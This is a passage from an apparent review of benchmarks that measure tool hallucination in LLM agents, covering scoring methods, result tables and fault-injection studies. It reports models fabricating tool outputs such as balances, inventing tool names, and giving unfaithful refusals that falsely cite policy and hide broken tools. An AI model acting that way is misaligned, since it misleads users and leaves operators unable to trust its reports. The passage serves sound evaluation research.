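A little arithmetic shows how difficult. Let s be the share of unsolvable tasks that a model recognises as unsolvable, p the share of those for which it also gives the right plan, and m the share of those for which it then describes the missing tool correctly. If an error at one level always carries over to the next, the three scores are s, sp and spm. Averaged with equal weights, they give

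total = s(1 + p + pm) / 3

A model that recognises only half of the impossible tasks but handles those perfectly (s = 0.5, p = m = 1) gets a total of 50%. A model that recognises 90% of them but gets only half of the plans right, and then half of the descriptions (s = 0.9, p = m = 0.5), gets 52.5%. The totals are nearly the same, but the first model needs to recognise more impossible tasks and the second needs to plan better. The level scores show this difference, at 50, 50 and 50 for the first model and 90, 45 and 22.5 for the second. However, the 22.5 makes the second model look worse at describing missing tools than it is, because it gets half of the descriptions right once it has recognised the task and planned correctly.

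The remedy is to score each stage only on the tasks that passed the stage before. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the two stages of a tool call. It measures t, the share of requests for which the model picks a wrong or unavailable tool, and then u, the share of the remaining calls with faulty arguments. The overall error rate is t + (1 − t)u. Reporting the two rates separately showed that five published methods for reducing hallucination changed the choice of tools but barely changed argument errors.

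Conditional scores mark each model on a different set of tasks, so a model that passes the first stage only on easy tasks may look strong at the second. Qi and colleagues dealt with this by repeating their comparison on the requests for which every system had picked the right tool. ToolBeHonest would benefit from the same check. It could also give the model the correct answer to each level before asking about the next, so that an early mistake would no longer affect the later answers.

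### Plans, calls and answer formats

Ross and colleagues describe ToolBeHonest as measuring tool hallucination only implicitly, through judgements of solvability. That is slightly harsh, because a Level 2 plan that includes `transcribe_audio` explicitly names the invented tool. But a plan only states what the model would do. No tool runs, so the model never receives an error message that might make it stop, and it never has to write a final answer that might contain a made-up transcript. The earlier comparison of asking models with watching them showed that a model's statements about a gap can be better or worse than its actions.

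The solvability question already gives models a hint, and `UnsolvableQuery` may also help some of them by indicating that a step can have no solution.

For other models, the marker may be an obstacle. A model that writes "I have no tool for this step, so I would ask the user for a transcript" has understood the situation but has not selected the marker. Models trained on tasks with a similar "none of these" option would find the format easier, however honest they are in ordinary use. Ross and colleagues point out that the order and number of answer options can change a model's accuracy, and in their own benchmark they wrote each tool call in the syntax the model under test expected. A simple test for ToolBeHonest would be to rename the marker, or let the model describe the gap in its own words, and see whether the ranking of models changes.

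### Separating the plan from its execution

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates plans, but it then tests whether better plans lead to better actions. The benchmark has 4,209 cases from 22 subject areas, some with images or video. In 1,109 of them, the model sees a request and a toolset and must write a complete plan before calling any tools, giving the tool, the arguments and a reason for each step. In another 900, it receives the record of a half-finished task, including the tool outputs so far, and must choose the next one to three actions.

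A judge then decides whether the plan would work, grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and labels any errors as one or more of six types: misunderstanding the goal, leaving the task incomplete, breaking a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and hallucination (unsupported facts or intermediate results). A plan that differs from the reference does not count as illogical if it is feasible and meets the constraints.

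Zhang and colleagues get diagnostic depth by asking the model more questions, whereas Sun and colleagues ask the judge more questions instead. Sun and colleagues' design avoids giving the model hints through extra questions, but its diagnosis depends on the judge's ability to tell six kinds of error apart.

The table gives the percentage of responses that were correct and the percentage that contained a hallucination, for six of the twelve models.

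| Model | Complete plans correct | Next actions correct | Hallucination in complete plans | Hallucination in next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.8 | 60.2 | 25.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 10.7 | 49.6 | 32.8 | 1.3 |

Qwen3VL-30B made something up in a third of its complete plans but in hardly any of its next actions. This is probably because a model writing a whole plan in advance has to describe step four without knowing what step three will return, so it invents the result. A complete plan is also longer, which gives the model more chances to make something up. The two rates come from different cases, but when Sun and colleagues compared the two formats on the same 300 underlying samples, they again found complete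 plans harder. ToolBeHonest also asks for whole plans in advance, so some of the hallucinations it provokes might never occur in a model that acts one step at a time and reads what each tool returns.

The grades measure partial success, which the correct-or-not figure leaves out. GPT-4o got only 19.5% of its complete plans right, but its average grade was 0.62, which means many of its failed plans were partly sound.

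Another 400 cases are unsolvable, and the only correct response is to reject the task. Sun and colleagues made them from 100 solvable ones by adding contradictory constraints, deleting information, removing a tool or making an image unavailable. The figures are the percentage of tasks that each model rejected.

| Model | Contradiction | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
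| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 72 | 11 | 7 | 64 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 76 | 31 | 29 | 84 |

All six models rejected most of the contradictory tasks, whose instructions reveal the problem, but their results varied widely on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected three-quarters of the missing tools but only 11% of the missing images, so recognizing impossible tasks takes more than one skill. Model size was again a poor predictor of performance. Qwen3VL-32B rejected 29% of the tasks with a missing tool, compared with 7% for Qwen3VL-235B, although the larger model uses only 22 billion of its parameters at a time.

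Seven of the twelve models noticed missing tools no more easily than missing information, whereas missing tools were easier to notice in the tests by Yang and colleagues and in AgentAbstain. Writing an imaginary tool into a plan may be easier than calling one. Some models may also have planned a legitimate way around the missing tool, which a rejection rate cannot distinguish from inventing one. ToolBeHonest's Level 2 would at least require the model to name the step.

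To test whether planning scores relate to behaviour, Sun and colleagues took 200 tasks each from ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, two benchmarks that execute the tools. GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the tasks in three ways: without a plan, with a plan they wrote beforehand, and with the same plan revised once after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The critic gave a grade, the error types and an explanation, but no hidden answers.

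Revising the plan improved the results for all three models on both benchmarks, though much less than it improved the plans. On τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that were correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but its average reward for executing the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. GPT-4o's correct plans rose from 35.0% to 65.5% and its reward from 0.56 to 0.63. Part of the difference may arise because the critic used the same grades and error types that were then used to score the revised plans. Even so, a model that writes a much better plan may act only a little better, so a developer who sees high planning scores and poor results has reason to look for the fault in the execution.

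The same benchmark helps explain the puzzle about reply length. Sun and colleagues had six open-weight models review their own answers using the list of error types. Complete plans improved for all six, by 13 to 29 percentage points, but choices of the next action improved for none and got worse by 17 points for one model. More deliberation therefore helps open-weight models when they have a whole plan to check, but it can lead them to abandon a good decision when they have only one step to take.

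The remaining cases change the tools provided for the task. In 1,500 of them, Sun and colleagues added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's score for complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, but its score for next actions fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. In the other 300, a tool returned an error and a substitute was available. GPT-5 switched to the substitute in 76.3% of these cases and GPT-4o in 42.3%.

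Asking more questions about one task cannot show how much the answers depend on how its tools are declared. When Qi and colleagues replaced the correct tool with one that did the same job under another name, four recent strong models chose a wrong or unavailable tool 19.6–31.4% of the time, up from 3.9–8.6%. The models seem biased toward particular tools. Qi and colleagues also gave six models 300 requests with no toolset and sampled ten responses to each. On average, a model's most frequent tool name for a request accounted for 61–78% of its responses. Hallucination stayed low when the real tool matched that name, and otherwise rose with the strength of the bias.

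## Breadth of the toolset: missing and misleading tools

A benchmark can find out how much a model's behaviour depends on its toolset by keeping the user's request the same and changing only the tools. Let Y(q, T) be 1 if the model handles request q correctly with toolset T, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of switching from T to another toolset T′ is then

effect = average over all requests of [Y(q, T′) − Y(q, T)]

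Each request appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its difficulty, wording and subject cancel out, leaving the effect of the toolset plus some noise.

Liu and colleagues built AgentAbstain's pairs on this principle, changing only the request, the environment or the toolset. Their tools always give the same output for the same input and state, so they add no noise. A model that ignored the change and acted with probability p in both versions would act in the first and hold back in the second with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. A score well above that shows the model responded to the change.

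The model can still answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single pair, especially as Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model.

Swapping useful tools for useless ones takes away help and adds distraction at the same time, so it can also be unclear which of the two caused the effect. To separate them, a designer needs four toolsets: no tools, only the useful tools, only the useless tools, and both together.

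*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a small experiment with 15 requests. The researchers ran each request with a full list of tools, then again after deleting the tool it needed. Without that tool, Qwen 3 4B named a different one from the list in 10 of the 15 cases, Gemma 3 4B in 12 and Llama 3.1 8B in 13. The researchers also tried to predict the replacement from the models' internal activations just before they responded, using activations from before and after the deletion. In 21 cases only one of the two predictions was right, and in 18 of those it was the one from after the deletion. Since the request was the same both times, the shorter list must have changed the activations.

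### How ToolMATH is built

*TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varies the toolset on a much larger scale. It is built from MATH, a public collection of competition problems with worked solutions. A language model turns the steps of each solution into small Python functions, such as one that lists the common divisors of two integers. Each function becomes a tool, and the model under test sees its name, description and parameter list but not its code. The tools made from a problem's own solution are its gold tools, and those made from other problems serve as distractor tools. The benchmark has 7,699 questions and 12,369 tools.

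Choi and colleagues check this material in three stages:

1. They run each tool on five test inputs, and three models vote on whether each output fits the tool's description. The tool must pass all five votes.
2. Seven models, all small or fairly old, try each question with its gold tools. The question passes if at least one model answers it correctly and successfully uses a gold tool along the way.
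3. People inspect the rejected questions, repair the tools where they can, and repeat the checks.

The second stage favours easy questions, because a model such as GPT-4o mini or Llama 3 8B has usually solved them already. It also shows only that a successful model used the tool, not that the tool was necessary. Three of the seven checking models later appear in the results, which may inflate their scores with gold tools and exaggerate their losses when the toolset changes.

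If G is the set of gold tools and D a set of distractors, the model meets each question under three conditions:

- Gold-only: T = G
- Gold-present: T = G ∪ D
- Distractors-only: T = D

A run with no tools provides the fourth toolset. Choi and colleagues also vary how closely the distractors resemble the gold tools.

| Similarity level | How the distractors are chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | At random from other branches of mathematics |
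| 2 | At random from all branches |
| 3 | At random from the same branch |
| 4 | By closeness in meaning to a gold tool |
| 5 | By the number of mathematical keywords shared with the gold tools, with ties broken by closeness in meaning |

Level 4 uses embedding vectors and cosine similarity, as ToolBeHonest's scoring does. If e(t) is the vector for the name and description of a candidate t, its score is

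s(t) = the largest value of cos(e(t), e(g)) for any gold tool g

so it needs to resemble only one gold tool to rank highly.

For each question and level, Choi and colleagues fix an ordered list of 100 distractors and use the first 5, 10, 20 or 50, so each larger set contains all the smaller ones. If they drew a fresh sample for each size, a larger set might do more harm only because it happened to include one very misleading tool.

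### Missing gold tools do not make a task impossible

A distractor can sometimes substitute for a gold tool. In one distractors-only run, Qwen2.5-7B was asked to compute 2a + 3b for two complex numbers. It had a tool for adding two-dimensional vectors, so it treated each number as a vector, added repeatedly, and got the right answer, 1 + i.

GPT-4o mini found a less obvious route to the answer in a problem that asked for the number of vertical asymptotes of a curve. It needed the distinct real roots of x³ − 3x² + 3x − 1. One distractor tool solved a different kind of equation, but the model chose settings that turned that equation into this cubic. The tool returned the single root 1, and the model correctly answered that there was one asymptote.

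Both runs are good tool use, so declining would not have been the right response. ToolMATH also gives no credit for declining, because each run must end with a numeric answer. It measures whether a model can still succeed when its tools change, whereas ToolBeHonest's scenarios reward a model for recognising that it can't succeed. When Sun and colleagues remove a tool, they avoid the problem of substitutes by rewriting the request to demand that tool, so a workaround fails to do what the user asked.

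### The main results

This table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly and the percentage on which it made at least one valid tool call. The second and third conditions use five Level 3 distractors.

| Model | Correct, gold-only | Correct, gold-present | Correct, distractors-only | Called a tool, gold-only | Called a tool, gold-present | Called a tool, distractors-only |
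|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 5.4 | 18.9 | 17.6 |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 89.1 | 75.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.9 | 55.3 | 49.8 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 21.5 | 14.6 | 8.1 | 90.7 | 86.4 | 92.9 |

Removing the gold tools lowered the three stronger models' scores by less than one percentage point. Llama 3 8B gave fewer than half as many correct answers, and called tools slightly more often when none was meant for the task.

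One objection is that strong models can solve these problems without tools, so their accuracy shows little about how honestly they use tools. GPT-5 called a tool on only 3.9% of questions when given gold tools and 0.3% when given distractors. If the toolset affects answers only through calls, switching from gold tools to distractors could have changed its accuracy by at most about four points. We therefore can't predict from its 99.0% score what it would do if it needed a tool and didn't have one.

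### Accuracy with and without tool calls

Choi and colleagues partly answer this objection by splitting accuracy according to whether the model called a tool. If r is the share of questions with a valid call, A₁ the accuracy on those questions and A₀ the accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy should be

A = rA₁ + (1 − r)A₀

For Llama 3 8B with gold tools, this gives 0.907 × 23.7% + 0.093 × 0.2%, or about 21.5%.

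| Model | With a call, gold-only | With a call, gold-present | With a call, distractors-only | No call, gold-present | No call, distractors-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Claude 4.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.8 | 55.7 | 40.8 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
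| Llama 3 8B | 23.7 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The call rates are more informative than the accuracies for the strong models. Claude 4.6 called tools on 65.6% of questions when the tools fitted the question and 15.2% when they didn't, with almost no loss of accuracy, so it was choosing its tools sensibly. Gemini 3.1 Pro called tools more often when only distractors were available, with no visible harm. Llama 3 8B kept calling tools and was usually wrong.

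The call rates can support a causal reading because every model faces the same questions in each condition, but comparing accuracy with and without a tool call can't, because the model decides when to call one. With gold tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.4% of the questions where it called a tool and 99.7% of the others. The tools may have misled it, or it may have called them mostly on harder questions.

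Some of the split accuracies must also be wrong. When given only distractors, GPT-4o mini scored 40.8% with calls and 39.7% without, but 49.8% overall. An average can't be higher than both of its parts. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B have the same problem, while those for the three stronger models are consistent to within half a point.

Neither measure detects whether a model made up a tool's output. Choi and colleagues look for this only in failed runs, so they would miss a model that invented an output and still reached the right answer. People labelled the failed runs using nine kinds of error. One label covers calls to tools that don't exist, and another covers both invented tool output and ordinary faulty reasoning.

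Choi and colleagues also found from the labels that, once the gold tools were gone, Llama 3 8B's errors in choosing tools accompanied nearly every other kind of error. This may partly follow from the definitions. Calling an irrelevant tool counts as a selection error, and most of the tools in that condition are irrelevant, so the label will be common in failed runs whatever else went wrong.

### Adaptability and robustness

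Choi and colleagues also measure how many of a model's successes survive a change of toolset. For a condition C, the retention rate is

R(C) = (questions correct with gold tools only and under C) / (questions correct with gold tools only)

Adaptability is R in the distractors-only setting at Level 1. Robustness at a given level is R in the gold-present setting with distractors from that level. Choi and colleagues report both as percentages for the three weaker models.

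| Model | Adaptability | Robustness, Level 1 | Robustness, Level 4 | Robustness, Level 5 | Robustness, average of all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6 | 66.1 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 70.1 |

Making the distractor tools more similar to the correct one increased the harm to Qwen2.5-7B, made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini, and reduced the harm to Llama 3 8B. The Llama result makes sense if the model often picks the wrong tool, because a wrong tool that does nearly the same thing as the right one does less harm.

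The retention rate leaves out questions that a model answers correctly only after losing the gold tools. GPT-4o mini answered 57.9% of questions correctly with gold tools and still answered 59.7% of those correctly without them, or about 35% of all questions. Yet it answered 49.8% correctly in the main distractors-only test. That test used Level 3 distractors instead of Level 1, but the difference suggests that the model got many questions right only after it lost the gold tools.

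Some of these changes may be noise. Running the gold-only condition twice would show how many successes a model loses when nothing changes, and Robustness scores near 90% are hard to interpret without that figure. A high Adaptability score can mean either that a model found a substitute tool or that it ignored tools altogether. GPT-5 would score about 99% on this measure because it mostly doesn't use the tools.

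These are the percentages correct for all four toolsets on questions that need two dependent steps, with five Level 1 distractors.

| Model | No tools | Gold tools | Gold tools and distractors | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76 | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88 | 88 | 92 | 74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57 | 61 | 57 | 20 |

In ToolMATH, distractors lowered Llama 3 8B's score by only 4 points when it also had the gold tools, but by 37 points when it didn't. It would have done far better with no tools. This is the paper's most useful result for studying hallucination, because it shows a model failing to answer questions it could have answered alone because it used tools that didn't fit. With 50 distractors instead of 5, its score recovered to 48%, perhaps because a longer list is more likely to contain something usable.

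### Hop counts and harder questions

ToolMATH measures chain length by counting hops, the steps that must happen one after another. A language model lists the steps in the official solution and goes through them in order. It puts each step into an existing group if the step doesn't need that group's output, and otherwise starts a new group. The number of groups is the hop count.

Taken literally, this rule can give too few hops. Suppose step 2 needs the result of step 1, and step 3 needs only the result of step 2. Step 3 doesn't directly need step 1's result, so it could join step 1's group, which would give two hops for a chain of three. It would be safer to give each step a depth one greater than that of the deepest step it relies on.

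Accuracy falls as the hop count rises, even when models are given only the gold tools. In that setting, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84% at two hops, 68% at five and 47% at six. Choi and colleagues conclude that chain length is the main source of difficulty and that similar distractors make long chains harder still, but their evidence about distractors is weak. Averaged over the four distractor counts, GPT-4o mini's score at five hops fell from 70% with Level 1 distractors to 67% with Level 5, while Qwen2.5-7B's score at six hops rose from 55% to 59%.

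The results for the longest chains are even less informative, because every score for eight or more hops is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that each is based on only seven questions. The questions in this breakdown also seem easier than the full set, since GPT-4o mini scored at least 60% at every length up to six hops but only 57.9% in the main table.

Choi and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of calls a model made. The weaker models became less accurate as the number rose. GPT-5 stayed near 100%, but its curve stops early because it rarely made many calls, so the plot doesn't show how well it handles long chains.

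The 329 questions in ToolMATH-Hard depend more on tools. They come from problems whose automatically generated tools failed the checks, and people wrote 362 new tools for them. On seven-hop questions, gold tools raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 18% to 77%, GPT-4o mini's from 9% to 59% and Llama 3 8B's from 5% to 55%. But on four-hop questions, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 42% to 23% with tools.

### Questions that no model can answer alone

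Harder mathematics problems only temporarily address the objection that strong models can manage without tools. In late 2026, AI systems are proving famous conjectures, so the best ones don't need a calculator for competition problems.

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) presents FuncBenchGen, a system that generates a new set of functions for each test. The functions have meaningless names such as `func_yep`, and each variable has a random three-digit value. The model must find one of these values by calling the functions in the right order. Because the values are random, it can't know the answer from training or work it out without calling the functions. A function that receives a wrong input returns a random wrong number without reporting an error.

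FuncBenchGen has two kinds of distractor functions. Connected distractors accept a type of value that the useful functions produce, so they look like a possible next step. Disconnected ones share no types with the useful functions. Most of the seven models tested did worst with connected distractors. Disconnected ones made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but GPT-5 did slightly better with them than with no distractors. Whether a distractor could plausibly fit into the chain of function calls therefore seems to matter more than how many there are.

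The errors show that a benchmark should look for unfounded arguments in calls that look valid. Calls to functions that didn't exist made up 2.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 0.0% of every other model's. For each of the seven models, about two-thirds or more of the errors came from calling a function before finding a value the function needed. For GPT-5, the share was 79.6% of 6,054 errors. To make such a call, the model must fill in the missing value with some number, which it may invent or take from another variable, as GPT-5 did in one example.

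Maekawa and colleagues then had each function repeat all the values found so far along with its own result. This added no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on tasks needing five functions rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Many of its errors were therefore failures to keep track of earlier values, and a developer can reduce such errors without retraining the model.

### Invented tool names on the Berkeley leaderboard

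*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of tool calls and comes from the Berkeley group that built Gorilla. It tests single calls, several calls at once, and longer tasks in which earlier actions affect later ones. It checks many calls by their structure, without running the tools, so it can cover thousands of functions.

In BFCL's irrelevance test, none of the declared tools fits the request, so the model should not make a call. EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark, *BFCL v4*, lists 5,106 items, of which 1,124 test irrelevance. When Patil and colleagues published the benchmark, they reported that top models did very well on one-off questions but still had trouble deciding when not to act.

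The irrelevance test is less diagnostic than a paired design. It uses different requests from the tests that provide a suitable tool, so a difference in scores may come from the requests rather than the missing tool. A model can also pass by making no call and then inventing an answer, a problem When2Call addresses.

Akash and Gupta used BFCL's multi-turn tasks to study how often models invent tool names. They found no invented names in 2,599 calls by Anthropic models and a peak rate of 1.87% in the Qwen3 family.

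Within the Qwen3 family, the distractors most often involved in these errors changed with model size. They were tools with similar names for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, random tools for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and synonyms for the 14-billion-parameter model. This comparison rests on only 14 invented names, so it is weak evidence that small models confuse spellings and larger ones confuse meanings. Akash and Gupta also ran compressed versions of the Qwen3 models, which may behave differently from the originals.

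Akash and Gupta had better evidence for a simple fix. Their software compares each call with the list of real tools and, if the tool doesn't exist, sends the model a structured "tool not found" message and lets it try again once. The number of invented names fell from 14 in 973 calls to none in 945. If the fix had no effect, the chance of all 14 occurring in the calls made without it would be about 1 in 14,000. On Qwen3-8B, the message worked just as well when it didn't list the real tools. Akash and Gupta advise against using the fix on every model, because the Anthropic models had no invented names to remove and passed slightly fewer tasks with it.

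These low rates apply to models that can see which tools they have. Agents that recommend add-ons from memory still often invent names, and the older models in When2Call often wrote tool calls when they had no tools.

### Which toolsets still separate current models

Counting invented tool names no longer reveals much about the best models when they are given the toolset. ToolMATH's overall accuracy also reveals little about them, because its three strongest models scored within 1.4 points of one another in every condition. Their tool-call rates differ widely, but a model can answer well with a low rate like GPT-5's or a higher one like Claude's.

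Removing a tool that has no substitute still separates models well. On AgentAbstain's pairs with an inadequate toolset, the 17 models ranged from 38.0% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models sometimes did worse. GPT-5.1 scored 40.5%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 55.6%, compared with 75.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a middling score has a margin of error of around 16 points, and small differences between models mean little.

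Models with similar scores can also fail in different ways. Liu and colleagues report how often a model abstained on the impossible version of a task when it had handled the possible version correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 always did, so all the points missing from its 80.0% score were lost on tasks it should have completed. GPT-5.5 scored 75.4%. It handled about 97% of the possible versions correctly, but abstained on only 77.8% of the impossible versions of those tasks. On this evidence, Opus is the better choice for a developer worried about made-up results, even though the two overall scores are statistically indistinguishable.

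Misleading tools remain difficult when there are many of them or when they closely resemble the right ones. They lowered GPT-5's planning scores in tests by Sun and colleagues. *Δτ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on a large, changing collection of tools, found the same weakness in GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model found 90.36% of the relevant tools, but only 19.90% of the tools it selected were relevant. In a separate test, limiting the toolset to the right subject area, and then to the tools for the task, made it easier for DeepSeek-V3.2 to identify the ones it needed. Selecting too many tools leaves a model with many plausible wrong choices when it writes a call, though it isn't a hallucination in itself.

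## Breadth of tool results: failed and unexpected returns

A model can choose the right tool and call it correctly but still mislead the user, because the result may be missing, wrong or unexpected. To study this, benchmark designers keep the request and the toolset fixed and vary the result. They usually do this through fault injection, a software engineering method in which one part of a system is made to fail on purpose to see how the rest responds. Software between the tool and the model replaces the real result with one the designer has chosen.

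The payload can put the model in one of three situations.

| Condition | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled failure | A balance lookup returns `status: error` after a timeout | Report that the lookup failed |
| Unsignalled failure | The lookup returns `status: ok`, but the balance reads `#Zx!!` | Notice that this is not a balance and say so |
| Valid but unexpected result | A share price tool returns $247.83, and the model remembers about $180 | Report $247.83 |

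A model should doubt a payload marked as a success when the tool has failed without signalling it, and trust a payload that looks wrong when the result is valid but unexpected. A benchmark that covers only one of these cases can give a high score to a model that simply doubts or believes every result.

### A forced call and an unusable payload

Sethi and colleagues built 1,024 items to isolate what a model does after a tool fails. The items cover 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank, a stockroom and a medical records service, and eight types of failure, with eight items for each combination. Each request asks for one exact value that is available only through the tool, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The test software forces the model to call the tool on its first turn, allows more calls on the next two turns, and then blocks them. Every call returns the same unusable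 payload, so retrying never helps.

A judge sees the request, the payload, the response and the tool declaration, and chooses one of four labels. For the corrupted balance, they work like this:

| Label | What the model tells the user |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The account service returned something unreadable, so there is no balance to give |
| Unfaithful refusal | It is not able to look up account balances |
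| Hedged | The balance appears to be `#Zx!!`, but this may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is `#Zx!!`, with no warning |

The refusal is unfaithful because looking up balances is exactly what the tool does. If N is the number of failed lookups, and N_F and N_U are the numbers of fabrications and unfaithful refusals, the dishonest rate is

DR = (N_F + N_U) / N

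As in most benchmarks, the label implies nothing about motive.

Unfaithful refusals hide broken software, because an operator who reads one thinks the model is following a policy and has no reason to check the tool. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) described them earlier and found that the developer's instructions can cause them. With a neutral prompt, four models produced one unfaithful refusal in 396 responses. After Singh added standard wording about protecting privacy and restricted data, the models produced 15 in 380, nine of them about medical records.

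The label's accuracy depends on the judge's information about the tool. In 336 of the 1,024 items, the request asks for something outside the tool's declared purpose, so "I can't look that up" is true. The judge still labeled some of these refusals unfaithful, and a human reviewer rejected all ten of those labels that the researchers sampled. Sethi and colleagues therefore base their main results on the other 688 items.

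### Rates by type of failure

The table gives the dishonest rate, in percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 86 items for each type of failure. The deployment prompt includes an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returns, and the neutral prompt omits it.

| Failure type | What the tool returns | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | `status: error` and an error code | 1.2 | 0.0 |
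| Timeout | `status: error` after the time limit | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Redacted | `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| Corrupted | Unreadable characters in place of the value | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Stale | Outdated information or an unavailable value | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| Wrong structure | A response without the needed field | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Empty | No data | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Truncated | A response cut off before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 |
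| All eight | | 10.17 | 14.10 |

The model was almost always honest when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, the model did worst if the result contained something else in place of the expected value. The overall figure of 14.10% weights each type equally, and the average for the six types without an error signal is 18.8%.

The 45.3% for redacted values probably overstates the harm, because it counts both "Your balance is [REDACTED]" and a made-up balance as fabrication. A user can at least see that something is hidden in the first case, but not in the second.

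Explicit error signals also mattered in longer tasks. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, injecting one fault into each run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may be general caution rather than detection. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters require different repairs, yet the models noticed all three at nearly the same rate, which suggests they were reacting to the error message itself.

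### Prompts that raise or lower the rate

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software package that comes with its own prompts. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. They then tested three of them. The dishonest rate was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI, whose prompt has the most forceful wording about giving a final answer. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures aren't directly comparable with the 14.10% above because they come from a simpler test, in which the model responds once to a prepared transcript.

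The most effective fix was a short prompt addition that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering, with `FAILED` required if the tool had returned an error, nothing, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text or data of the wrong shape. This cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87% (97 items to 6). Telling the model to verify the payload, without giving it a failure status to declare, cut the rate only to 6.54%. The status line also helped with the framework prompts. On the held-out half of the domains, CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

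Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. The results fit this conclusion, but the instruction also lists the failures in the test almost one by one, which may account for part of the gain.

A more serious problem is that the tool fails in every item, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` and declined to answer would get a perfect score. This also affects the researchers' proposal to use the `FAILED` line as an automatic alarm. Between 99.7% and 99.9% of the responses that declared a failure were honest reports, but a false alarm was impossible because no payload in the test was good. Developers should try the instruction with working tools before relying on it.

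The evidence also comes mainly from one small model from 2025. Three other models, tested under fewer conditions, changed in the same direction when the prompt changed. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family as the main model and may favour its style, and one person checked only 30 of its labels. These limitations hardly affect the finding that the models almost never passed on a doubtful value with a warning. The judge labelled only one of 5,111 responses as hedged.

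### Partial data that looks complete

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that truncation is harmful, in contrast to the 3.5% in the table above. They gave agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. Four models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. A judge compared each final answer with the correct one. The table below gives the percentage of runs with each outcome for five of the faults and for all nine together.

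| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Locked database | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |
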